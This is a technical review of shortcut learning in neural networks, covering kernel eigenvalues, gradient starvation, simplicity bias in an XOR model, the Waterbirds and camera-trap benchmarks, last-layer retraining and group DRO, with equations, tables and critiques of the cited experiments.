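For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the dot product x·z. If the data are centred on zero, each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that direction. This variance is half the mean squared distance between two random examples along the same direction. How fast a linear network learns a feature therefore depends directly on how much squared Euclidean distance the feature accounts for.

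If two uncorrelated features have the same variance, amplifying one fourfold makes its eigenvalue 16 times as large as the other's. When the error on the amplified feature has fallen to 1% of its original size, the error on the other has fallen only to 75%.

Lim and colleagues showed that a feature can also gain a large eigenvalue by being common. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut gives the right label. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

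λ_k = V + π_k||μ_k||²,

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ||μ_k|| is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

Learning speed matters because the network does not eventually learn everything equally well, as Lim and colleagues proved. Their Proposition 3.2 implies that after training to the minimum of the squared error, the output at the centre of cluster k has the right sign but a size of only 1 − V/λ_k, where V measures the spread within clusters and the target is 1. Suppose all the centres are at distance 1 and V = 1. A cluster with 45% of the data gets an output of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. With V = 0.01, the outputs are 0.98 and 0.83. The lasting advantage of the majority therefore depends on the spread within clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assume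 to be very small in their proof.

This result also limits what margin control can achieve. Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the classifier's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would give, which still favours the majority clusters. Margin control worked on Puli and colleagues' data because a linear rule could give every example the same margin, which no linear rule can do when the examples are spread around their cluster centres.

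Lim and colleagues tested the account beyond linear networks by measuring how closely a set of labels matched the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made the shortcut labels match these eigenvectors more closely, as the distance argument predicts.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels in a ResNet18, but on Waterbirds with cross-entropy the average difference was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045. The shortcut labels were also chosen by looking at the trained network's own predictions, so they would be expected to be easy for that network to learn.

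### Why linear networks sometimes ignore size

Hermann and colleagues found little availability bias in linear networks, and their Theorem 3 states that wide linear networks have none. Yet the classifier of Puli and colleagues was linear and took the shortcut. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hermann and colleagues | Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
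| Data | 3,200 examples; the theory assumes the whole population | 1,000 examples |
| Noise coordinates | None | 298 |
| Loss | Squared error | Log-loss |

Theorem 3 does not resolve the conflict. Under its small-spread assumption, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, so every prediction function is a multiple of it. Rescaling a feature changes only the multiple, which does not affect the sensitivity measure. The theorem would therefore show no bias however strongly the function relied on one feature. But the function is proportional to α_s²μ_s z_s + α_c²μ_c z_c, so an amplified feature gets more weight.

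The loss provides a better explanation. When a coordinate is multiplied by 4, the linear rule with the lowest squared error gives it a quarter of the weight, so the predictions stay the same. For two classes of equal size, this rule has the same decision boundary as the optimal classifier that Hermann and colleagues used for comparison. A linear network trained for long enough on enough data will learn the same boundary, whatever the amplification.

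With log-loss, by contrast, training on separable classes approaches the max-margin rule, which depends on the scale of the coordinates. But scale alone is not enough to make this rule use the shortcut. Without the noise coordinates, the rule of Puli and colleagues would have to satisfy

w_y + B·w_z ≥ 1 for majority examples, and
w_y − B·w_z ≥ 1 for minority examples.

Adding the two conditions gives w_y ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w_y = 1 and w_z = 0. The classifier uses only the core feature, however large B is. According to Puli and colleagues, this is why Ahuja and colleagues, who assumed there were no noise coordinates, had earlier concluded that ordinary training learns only the core feature. With a large B, the shortest solution can rely on the shortcut, but only when there is noise to memorise.

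The finite sample also matters, because no classifier can memorise the noise in a whole population. Switching the loss to squared error would also help in the experiment of Puli and colleagues. With 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates, squared error has a single minimum, which gives the core feature a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

Networks still learn larger features faster in both settings. If training stops early, a linear network will have learned more of the larger feature, even if further training would have removed the bias. This fits the earlier estimate that Puli and colleagues' classifier had not converged after 50,000 passes. Hermann and colleagues found that the bias remained at the end of training in ReLU networks.

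### Networks that change as they train

The kernel account describes only very wide networks. Ordinary networks learn new features, so their kernels change. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, followed this process on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut. The network learned colour first, but the digit itself became dominant later. A fixed kernel can explain why colour came first, but not how later changes in the network's features affected the outcome. Adding random noise to the inputs increased the shortcut bias, and training with smaller batches reduced it. They also prove that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut while small batches favour the core feature, but the proof assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature.

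A network's earlier training also affects availability. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet18 to distinguish dogs from cats in data where fur colour was the shortcut. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal when it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many dogs and cats. The pixels were the same in both cases, so the distances between pictures were too.

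### Directions that a network cannot use

Euclidean distance treats all directions in the input alike, and so do fully connected networks before training, but many convolutional networks do not. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, tested this with two classes arranged as concentric circles on a plane in a high-dimensional input space, surrounded by noise. A fully connected network could learn to separate the circles however the plane was oriented, but ResNet18 usually failed when the orientation was random.

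Convolution alone does not cause the difference. The paper proves that at the start of training, convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections are equally sensitive to all directions on average. Pooling layers, which average over positions, change this. A small example from the paper shows how. A filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ slides over three pixels, and a pooling layer averages its two responses:

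f(x) = ½[θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃].

For the pattern (1, −1, 1), the terms cancel and the output is 0 for any choice of weights. Making this pattern a thousand times larger would move the inputs very far apart, but the output would still be 0, so the network could not use it. A feature's size therefore predicts its availability only in directions the architecture responds to.

The same restriction can override a preference for simple features. Movahedi and colleagues gave networks two ways to solve a task: a linear feature, and a pair of rings that required a curved boundary. When the linear feature lay in a direction that the architecture favoured, the networks used it and ignored the rings. As the researchers moved the linear feature towards less favoured directions, the networks relied more on the rings.

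## A simple feature that stops a network from learning a harder one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions of the input, such as the linear feature they favored over the pair of rings. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small batch of data. The network can use either a simple shortcut or a harder core feature. They prove that it learns the shortcut first, and that the shortcut then hinders learning of the core feature.

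### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ. The other coordinates are random noise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Usual value of x₃ |
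|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No linear rule can compute the label from x₁ and x₂. Its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, would have to be positive in the two middle rows and negative in the other two. But the scores in each pair of rows add up to 2b, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

Flipping any coordinate moves the input by the same distance, 2, so the shortcut is no larger than the core feature here. But both classes are centred at zero along x₁ and x₂, while along x₃, with λ = 0.1, their centres are at +0.8 and −0.8. The earlier rule of thumb, that networks favour the feature that separates the class centres more, therefore also predicts that the network will favour the shortcut.

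The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units. Unit j has input weights w_j and an output weight a_j, and the output is

f(x) = (1/p) · [a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_p·ReLU(w_p·x)].

Four ReLU units can compute XOR exactly, as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), because each absolute value needs only two units, |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Every training step uses new examples, so the network cannot memorise the minority examples the way the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did.

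### How the shortcut takes over

In the main simulation, LaBonte and Muthukumar used 100 coordinates, 10 units, a minority share of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 5,000 new examples per step. Each unit started with input weights of total length 0.01.

At the start all outputs are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence on the gradient. A unit is active on about half of the inputs, and among those x₃ agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ and disagrees in a share λ. One step therefore changes the unit's weight on x₃ by about

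η · a · (½ − λ).

This change has the same sign as the output weight a. If the weight on x₃ began with the opposite sign, it shrinks to zero and then grows with the same sign as a. After this very short phase, the two weights have the same sign in every unit.

The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. Gradient descent keeps a unit's output weight about as large as its input weights, so once the shortcut dominates the unit, each step increases the shortcut weight in proportion to its current size. With the simulation's settings, the weight grows by 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, per step and doubles about every 35 steps.

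The network starts learning XOR much more slowly than the shortcut. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, so a unit learns about XOR only from inputs where its weights on x₁ and x₂ decide whether it is active. Such inputs are rare at first because those two weights are small and the unit has many others. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d, which is 10 with 100 coordinates.

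By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the sign of x₃. Majority examples have a margin of about +γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ grows with the square of the shortcut weight. The margins now matter, because an example with margin m influences the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). The two groups push the shortcut weight in opposite directions, but both push towards XOR, which gives the right label in both. For λ = 0.1 the pushes are:

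| γ | From the majority | From the minority | On the shortcut (difference) | On XOR (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.073 | 0.169 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.195 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

The majority examples, nine-tenths of the data, lose most of their influence on training once the shortcut classifies them confidently. If the minority were only 0.1% of the data, the shortcut would keep growing up to a margin of 6.9, and the training signal for XOR would fall to 0.002. A large shortcut weight also slows the learning of XOR because it almost entirely determines whether a unit is active, which leaves even fewer inputs where x₁ and x₂ make a difference. In the simulation, the shortcut weights levelled off and the XOR weights stayed small.

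The main theorem is that after roughly log(d)/η steps, with high probability, the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − d^(−C) of majority examples and at most a fraction d^(−C) of minority examples, where C is a constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that training of about this length is enough to learn XOR when the shortcut is absent.

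The theorem describes the network at one point in training and does not rule out that it learns XOR later. It also requires the minority share to shrink towards zero, faster than 1/log(d), as the number of coordinates d grows. The other conditions are far from practice. Taken as a plain number, the required batch size for the simulation would be more than nine billion examples per step, but the simulation used 5,000. The theorem therefore does not cover the simulation, which is separate evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes. The proof covers only two-layer networks, inputs of +1 and −1, and a single feature of each kind.

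### What changes with a larger minority

If λ stays fixed, the shortcut weight stops growing when the pushes from the two groups balance, at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), but the push on XOR does not vanish. In simulations with a large enough minority, the shortcut weight rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR at around step 500. The minority margins eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly. The network still contained the shortcut, because its units had split into one set for XOR and another for the shortcut. Later retraining methods depend on a similar coexistence of features.

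LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case. For an idealised single unit, they calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut. If w₀ is the XOR weight when the shortcut levels off, and γ* is the balance point above, the number of steps is about

(1/η) · log(√γ* / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ*].

With w₀ = 0.001, cutting the minority from 10% to 1% makes the network take about 4.6 times as long to learn the core feature, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it take about 31 times as long. On this account, a rare minority delays learning the core feature but doesn't prevent it unless training stops too early.

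### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in the last phase is an instance of gradient starvation, which *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) had analysed for very wide networks. When a network learns one feature quickly, the examples that this feature classifies correctly stop contributing to the gradient, leaving too little signal to learn the other features.

"Gradient Starvation" defines a feature's strength as the square root of its kernel eigenvalue. A strong feature starves a weak one if making the strong one stronger lowers the trained network's response to the weak one. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on training depends on its total margin, so learning one feature affects how the network learns the other, whereas under squared error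 the network learns each eigenvector independently.

The team's simplest demonstration used two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The team then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network now learned to use only the horizontal axis, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

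Their main test of a remedy used coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Puli and colleagues later tested, reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey digits.

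Both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images whose colour pointed to the wrong label, so the penalised network had learned the colour shortcut too. Its predictions from colour were less confident, though, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

But this experiment is weak evidence for starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted at least 80%. A classifier trained to maximise training accuracy should therefore rely on colour even if no feature starves another. Spectral decoupling reached 70.0% training accuracy, lower than colour alone would give. The team also tuned all methods on the test environment, as was usual for this benchmark. The crescents are better evidence because the network did not use an axis that would have given it a safer boundary.

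### How strong the preference can be

In both XOR and the crescents, the network learns a linear feature instead of one that needs a bent boundary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along a line. With three slabs, one class is in the middle and the other is on both sides, so the boundary needs two pieces. XOR has this form along x₁ + x₂, which is 0 for one class and either −2 or +2 for the other.

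One dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The experiment tested which coordinates the trained networks used by replacing a coordinate's values with those from other randomly chosen examples, which breaks its link to the label. Doing this to the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance. Doing it to all 49 slab coordinates at once changed neither performance nor the distribution of the networks' scores. Networks trained without the linear coordinate used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were learnable.

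They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear and one three-slab coordinate. The weights on the linear coordinate grow, while those on the slab coordinate stay close to their initial values.

In an image test, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs had no effect, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the photographs were the only cue. The digits probably also separate the classes by a larger distance than the photographs do, since they are bright strokes in a fixed place on a black background. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of distance as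 well as the slab data can.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. When the linear coordinate was only 95% predictive and the seven-slab coordinates were perfectly predictive, fully connected networks still used only the linear one and scored about 95%. Without that coordinate they would have scored 100%. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

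Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are usually simple, but their datasets contain features that they built themselves. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that such work lacks a general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

### When several cues predict equally well

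Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared cues that people would recognise, using small pictures of geometric objects that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In training, the four cues always went together, so every object of the first colour also had the first shape, scale and orientation, and any one cue gave the right label. The test pictures combined the cues freely, so a network's answer showed which cue it followed.

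A fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer all followed colour nearly 100% of the time. In the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. The convolutional network also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little over ten random initialisations. When the researchers left colour out, the networks followed scale instead. The preference was weaker in photographs of faces, but the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age, so a shortcut can be a feature that it would be unethical to use.

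Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that far more weight settings implement simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn it almost perfectly on the training set. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This matches the order in which networks preferred the cues.

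They also trained networks to use shape, scale or orientation, perturbed the weights, and resumed training on the ambiguous pictures. With larger perturbations, these networks increasingly ended up using colour, whereas networks that started from a colour solution returned to it.

The complexity estimate measures how easily one kind of network can fit each cue, so it is not independent of the preference it is used to explain. A partial alternative explanation is the number of pixels each cue affects, since changing an object's colour changes all of its pixels, while rotating it changes mainly those near its edges.

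### When simplicity helps

Simplicity bias is also a common explanation of why networks generalise. A large network can fit its training data in countless ways, most of which give useless answers on new examples. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature is equally reliable in the training and test data, because failing to learn the weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

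Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off as a problem of compression. The learner picks the model with the lowest total cost,

bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per label, while the core feature takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05. The core feature becomes cheaper at 1,800 examples. Now add a model that also exploits subtle signs of where each example came from. It takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing, so it becomes cheapest at 90,000 examples, but it may fail on data from a new source. Between those two sizes, simplicity bias keeps the learner on the core feature.

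Applying this to the XOR data gives a similar picture to the training dynamics. The shortcut uses 0.47 extra bits per label with a 10% minority but only 0.08 with a 1% minority, so the smaller minority requires nearly six times as much data before the bits saved by XOR outweigh its added complexity. On coloured digits with added watermarks, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order their theory predicts.

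The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network learns first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that takes equally large steps along the strong and weak directions of each weight update. In their analysis, SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them together. They trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

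In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the simplicity bias by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. They replaced ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve results on validation data.

On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions gave almost no improvement. Searches that started from ReLU ended at a smooth variant much like GeLU, which is already widely used. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is near-optimal for image classification. The bias was harmful on many of the 16 tabular datasets they tried, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. On those datasets,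 the learned activation functions produced more complex functions and closed the gap with decision trees, which usually outperform neural networks on such data.

Another experiment trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label. With ReLU, the network used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when it had to rely on the photograph. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network use them more. But it was still less accurate on the photographs than a network that had to use them, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. Finding that activation function also required validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know about the shortcut beforehand. The collages are an image classification task too, so the verdict of "near-optimal"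 applies only when the test data resemble the training data.

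## Birds photographed on the wrong background

Researchers deliberately added the shortcuts in the digit collages, but ordinary photographs already contain one, because animals of a given kind tend to appear in the same surroundings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger three pictures of cows. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for the picture taken in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the two taken by the sea.

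Three pictures are weak evidence, so "Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The study used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. A network was trained on pictures from ten locations, then tested on new pictures from the same ten and on pictures from nine others. The table gives the share of animals it misclassified.

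| Input | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the error in new locations. But even with cropping, the error is still more than twice as high in new locations as in known ones, so the background can't be the whole cause. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. The mix of species probably isn't the explanation, because it was similar in both test sets.

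Training on all the pictures from each location instead of half of them raised accuracy on cropped animals in new locations only slightly, from 83.0% to 83.4%. Researchers still use this data. *WildIng* (2026) combines it with pictures from the Serengeti to test a wildlife model across continents.

### How Waterbirds works

A new camera location changes many things at once. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset, in which they controlled the background separately. They cut birds out of photographs from one collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on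 land and on water.

The table shows the four training groups. The accuracies come from a replication, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
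| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |

Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network did use the bird. It also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it must have partly memorised them.

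Early in training, the network was much closer to a pure background classifier. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Class imbalance may also contribute to this gap. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so "landbird" is the best guess for an ambiguous image, which lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land.

CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used earlier for hair colour, is usually used alongside Waterbirds. Its correlation between gender and hair colour comes from the original photographs rather than from pasting images together. About 44% of the photographs show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Being a man is therefore strong evidence against "blond", but being a woman does not make "blond" the likely answer, since only about a quarter of the women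 are blond.

### More reliance than the background justifies

Some reliance on the background can be optimal, so Hermann and colleagues compared a network with the statistically optimal classifier, as they had with artificial features. They sampled training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label in 99% of images, and varied how often the background matched it.

As the background became more predictive, a ResNet18 got better at classifying pictures where the background matched the bird and much worse at those where it didn't. The optimal classifier's performance changed far less, so predictivity alone doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird.

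They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird to cover more of it, removing patches of it, or taking away its colour. All three changes raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures. Enlarging the bird also makes the core feature bigger, so either effect could explain that improvement. The other two methods change only the background and should reduce the Euclidean distance between a land scene and a water scene, so their results fit the earlier account of why networks rely on large features. Networks pretrained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

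Lim and colleagues split the output of a small convolutional network into parts, one for each eigenvector of its kernel. On Waterbirds, the parts with the largest eigenvalues, which a network learns fastest, depended mainly on the background.

### Whether the network has learned the bird

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests might never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it might have learned this but given the background more weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested which explanation was right by replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50 on four versions of the data and measured worst-group accuracy.

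| Training images | Ordinary test images | Same birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When tested on birds without their backgrounds, the network trained on the usual 95% version recognised them almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background reached 94.0% accuracy.

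The paper also found that the network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As an invented example, suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", a gull adds 2 and a forest subtracts 3. A gull in a forest then scores −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though it responded correctly to the gull itself. On a grey background, the gull would score 2 and be classified as a waterbird.

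The network in the last row of the table could not have linked backgrounds with labels during its training on birds, yet it scored only 75.2% on the ordinary test images, about the same as the network trained on the 95% version. Unfamiliar clutter can apparently lower accuracy as much as a learned correlation does. A low score on mismatched pictures is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless there is also a comparison like the one Hermann and colleagues made by varying predictivity.

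### Retraining only the last layer

If the bird is present in the network's representation and merely has too little weight, changing the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer, which is a linear classifier:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
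3. Take a held-out set with known groups, and cut each group to the size of the smallest.
4. Compute the frozen network's representation of each of these images, and fit a new linear classifier to them, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. For hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. In the replication by Le and colleagues, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds on land and fell by four percentage points on landbirds on land. On average, 65% of the new weights for Waterbirds were zero.

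These results suggest that the problem is largely in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives further evidence by comparing ordinary training with a method that trains for the worst group and requires group labels for the training images. On Waterbirds, the specialised method scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. After both last layers were retrained, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1%. The specialised method had mainly produced a better last layer, and its representation of the bird was no better than the ordinary network's.

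Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the balance of the held-out set mattered most to the success of retraining. When the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. The method therefore depends on having data in which the shortcut fails often enough, though retraining only the last layer on such data takes little compute. The researchers had first suspected that gradient descent on fresh data finds a max-margin rule that ignores the background, but their experiments did not support this. Convergence to the max-margin rule was extremely slow, and the size of the smallest margin was a poor guide to group accuracy.

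### When the core feature is missing or mixed

Waterbirds is a favourable case for the claim that networks learn the core feature despite a spurious correlation, because most experiments on it start from a network trained on ImageNet, which already contains birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to such a ResNet-50 without training the rest on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the network on Waterbirds before fitting the new layer raised this to 92.9%, so the network had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training. A network that started from random weights was not competitive.

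Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the shortcut and a harder image as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could recover the core feature almost as well as if the network had trained on it alone. When the digit always matched, the trained networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the core feature when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not fully when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

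This is compatible with the XOR result, in which a shortcut that was almost always right suppressed a harder core feature. Suppression seems to require both a very reliable shortcut and a core feature that is much harder to learn. Waterbirds has neither when the network is pretrained on ImageNet. The two results conflict only if either is generalized to all neural networks.

A representation can also mix the two features. Le and colleagues studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had coloured patches stuck to the skin. After retraining the last layer, they inspected maps of where individual units responded. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some of these mixed units.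 Retraining it can change a unit's weight but not what the unit responds to.

The accuracy figures from this experiment are harder to interpret. To test malignant lesions with patches, the team had to paste patches onto the images:

| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
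| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion made almost no difference, so the patch does not seem to have caused those errors. The network had trained on more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, and much of the improvement may come from correcting that imbalance. After retraining, both kinds of lesion were easier to classify with a patch than without, possibly because the new layer could distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut.

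### Training on the worst group

Other remedies change how the whole network trains. The most direct one is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which earlier researchers had proposed and Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the largest of the group averages:

minimise over w: max over groups g of L_g(w),

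where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group, and all the weights add up to 1. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw an example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(s × loss), where s is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by the weight of the example's group.

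Groups with high losses gain influence. If s is 0.1 and one group's loss is 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by about 10% each time both weights have been updated.

Group DRO did not work well on its own, for the same reason that reweighting fails in large networks: once the network fits every training example, there is no worst group left to improve. It reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41.1% on hair colour, the same as ordinary training on hair colour. Group DRO works only if the network can't memorise the small groups. With a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength, it reached 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered the accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every example gets the rare group wrong first.

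Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave 91.4%.

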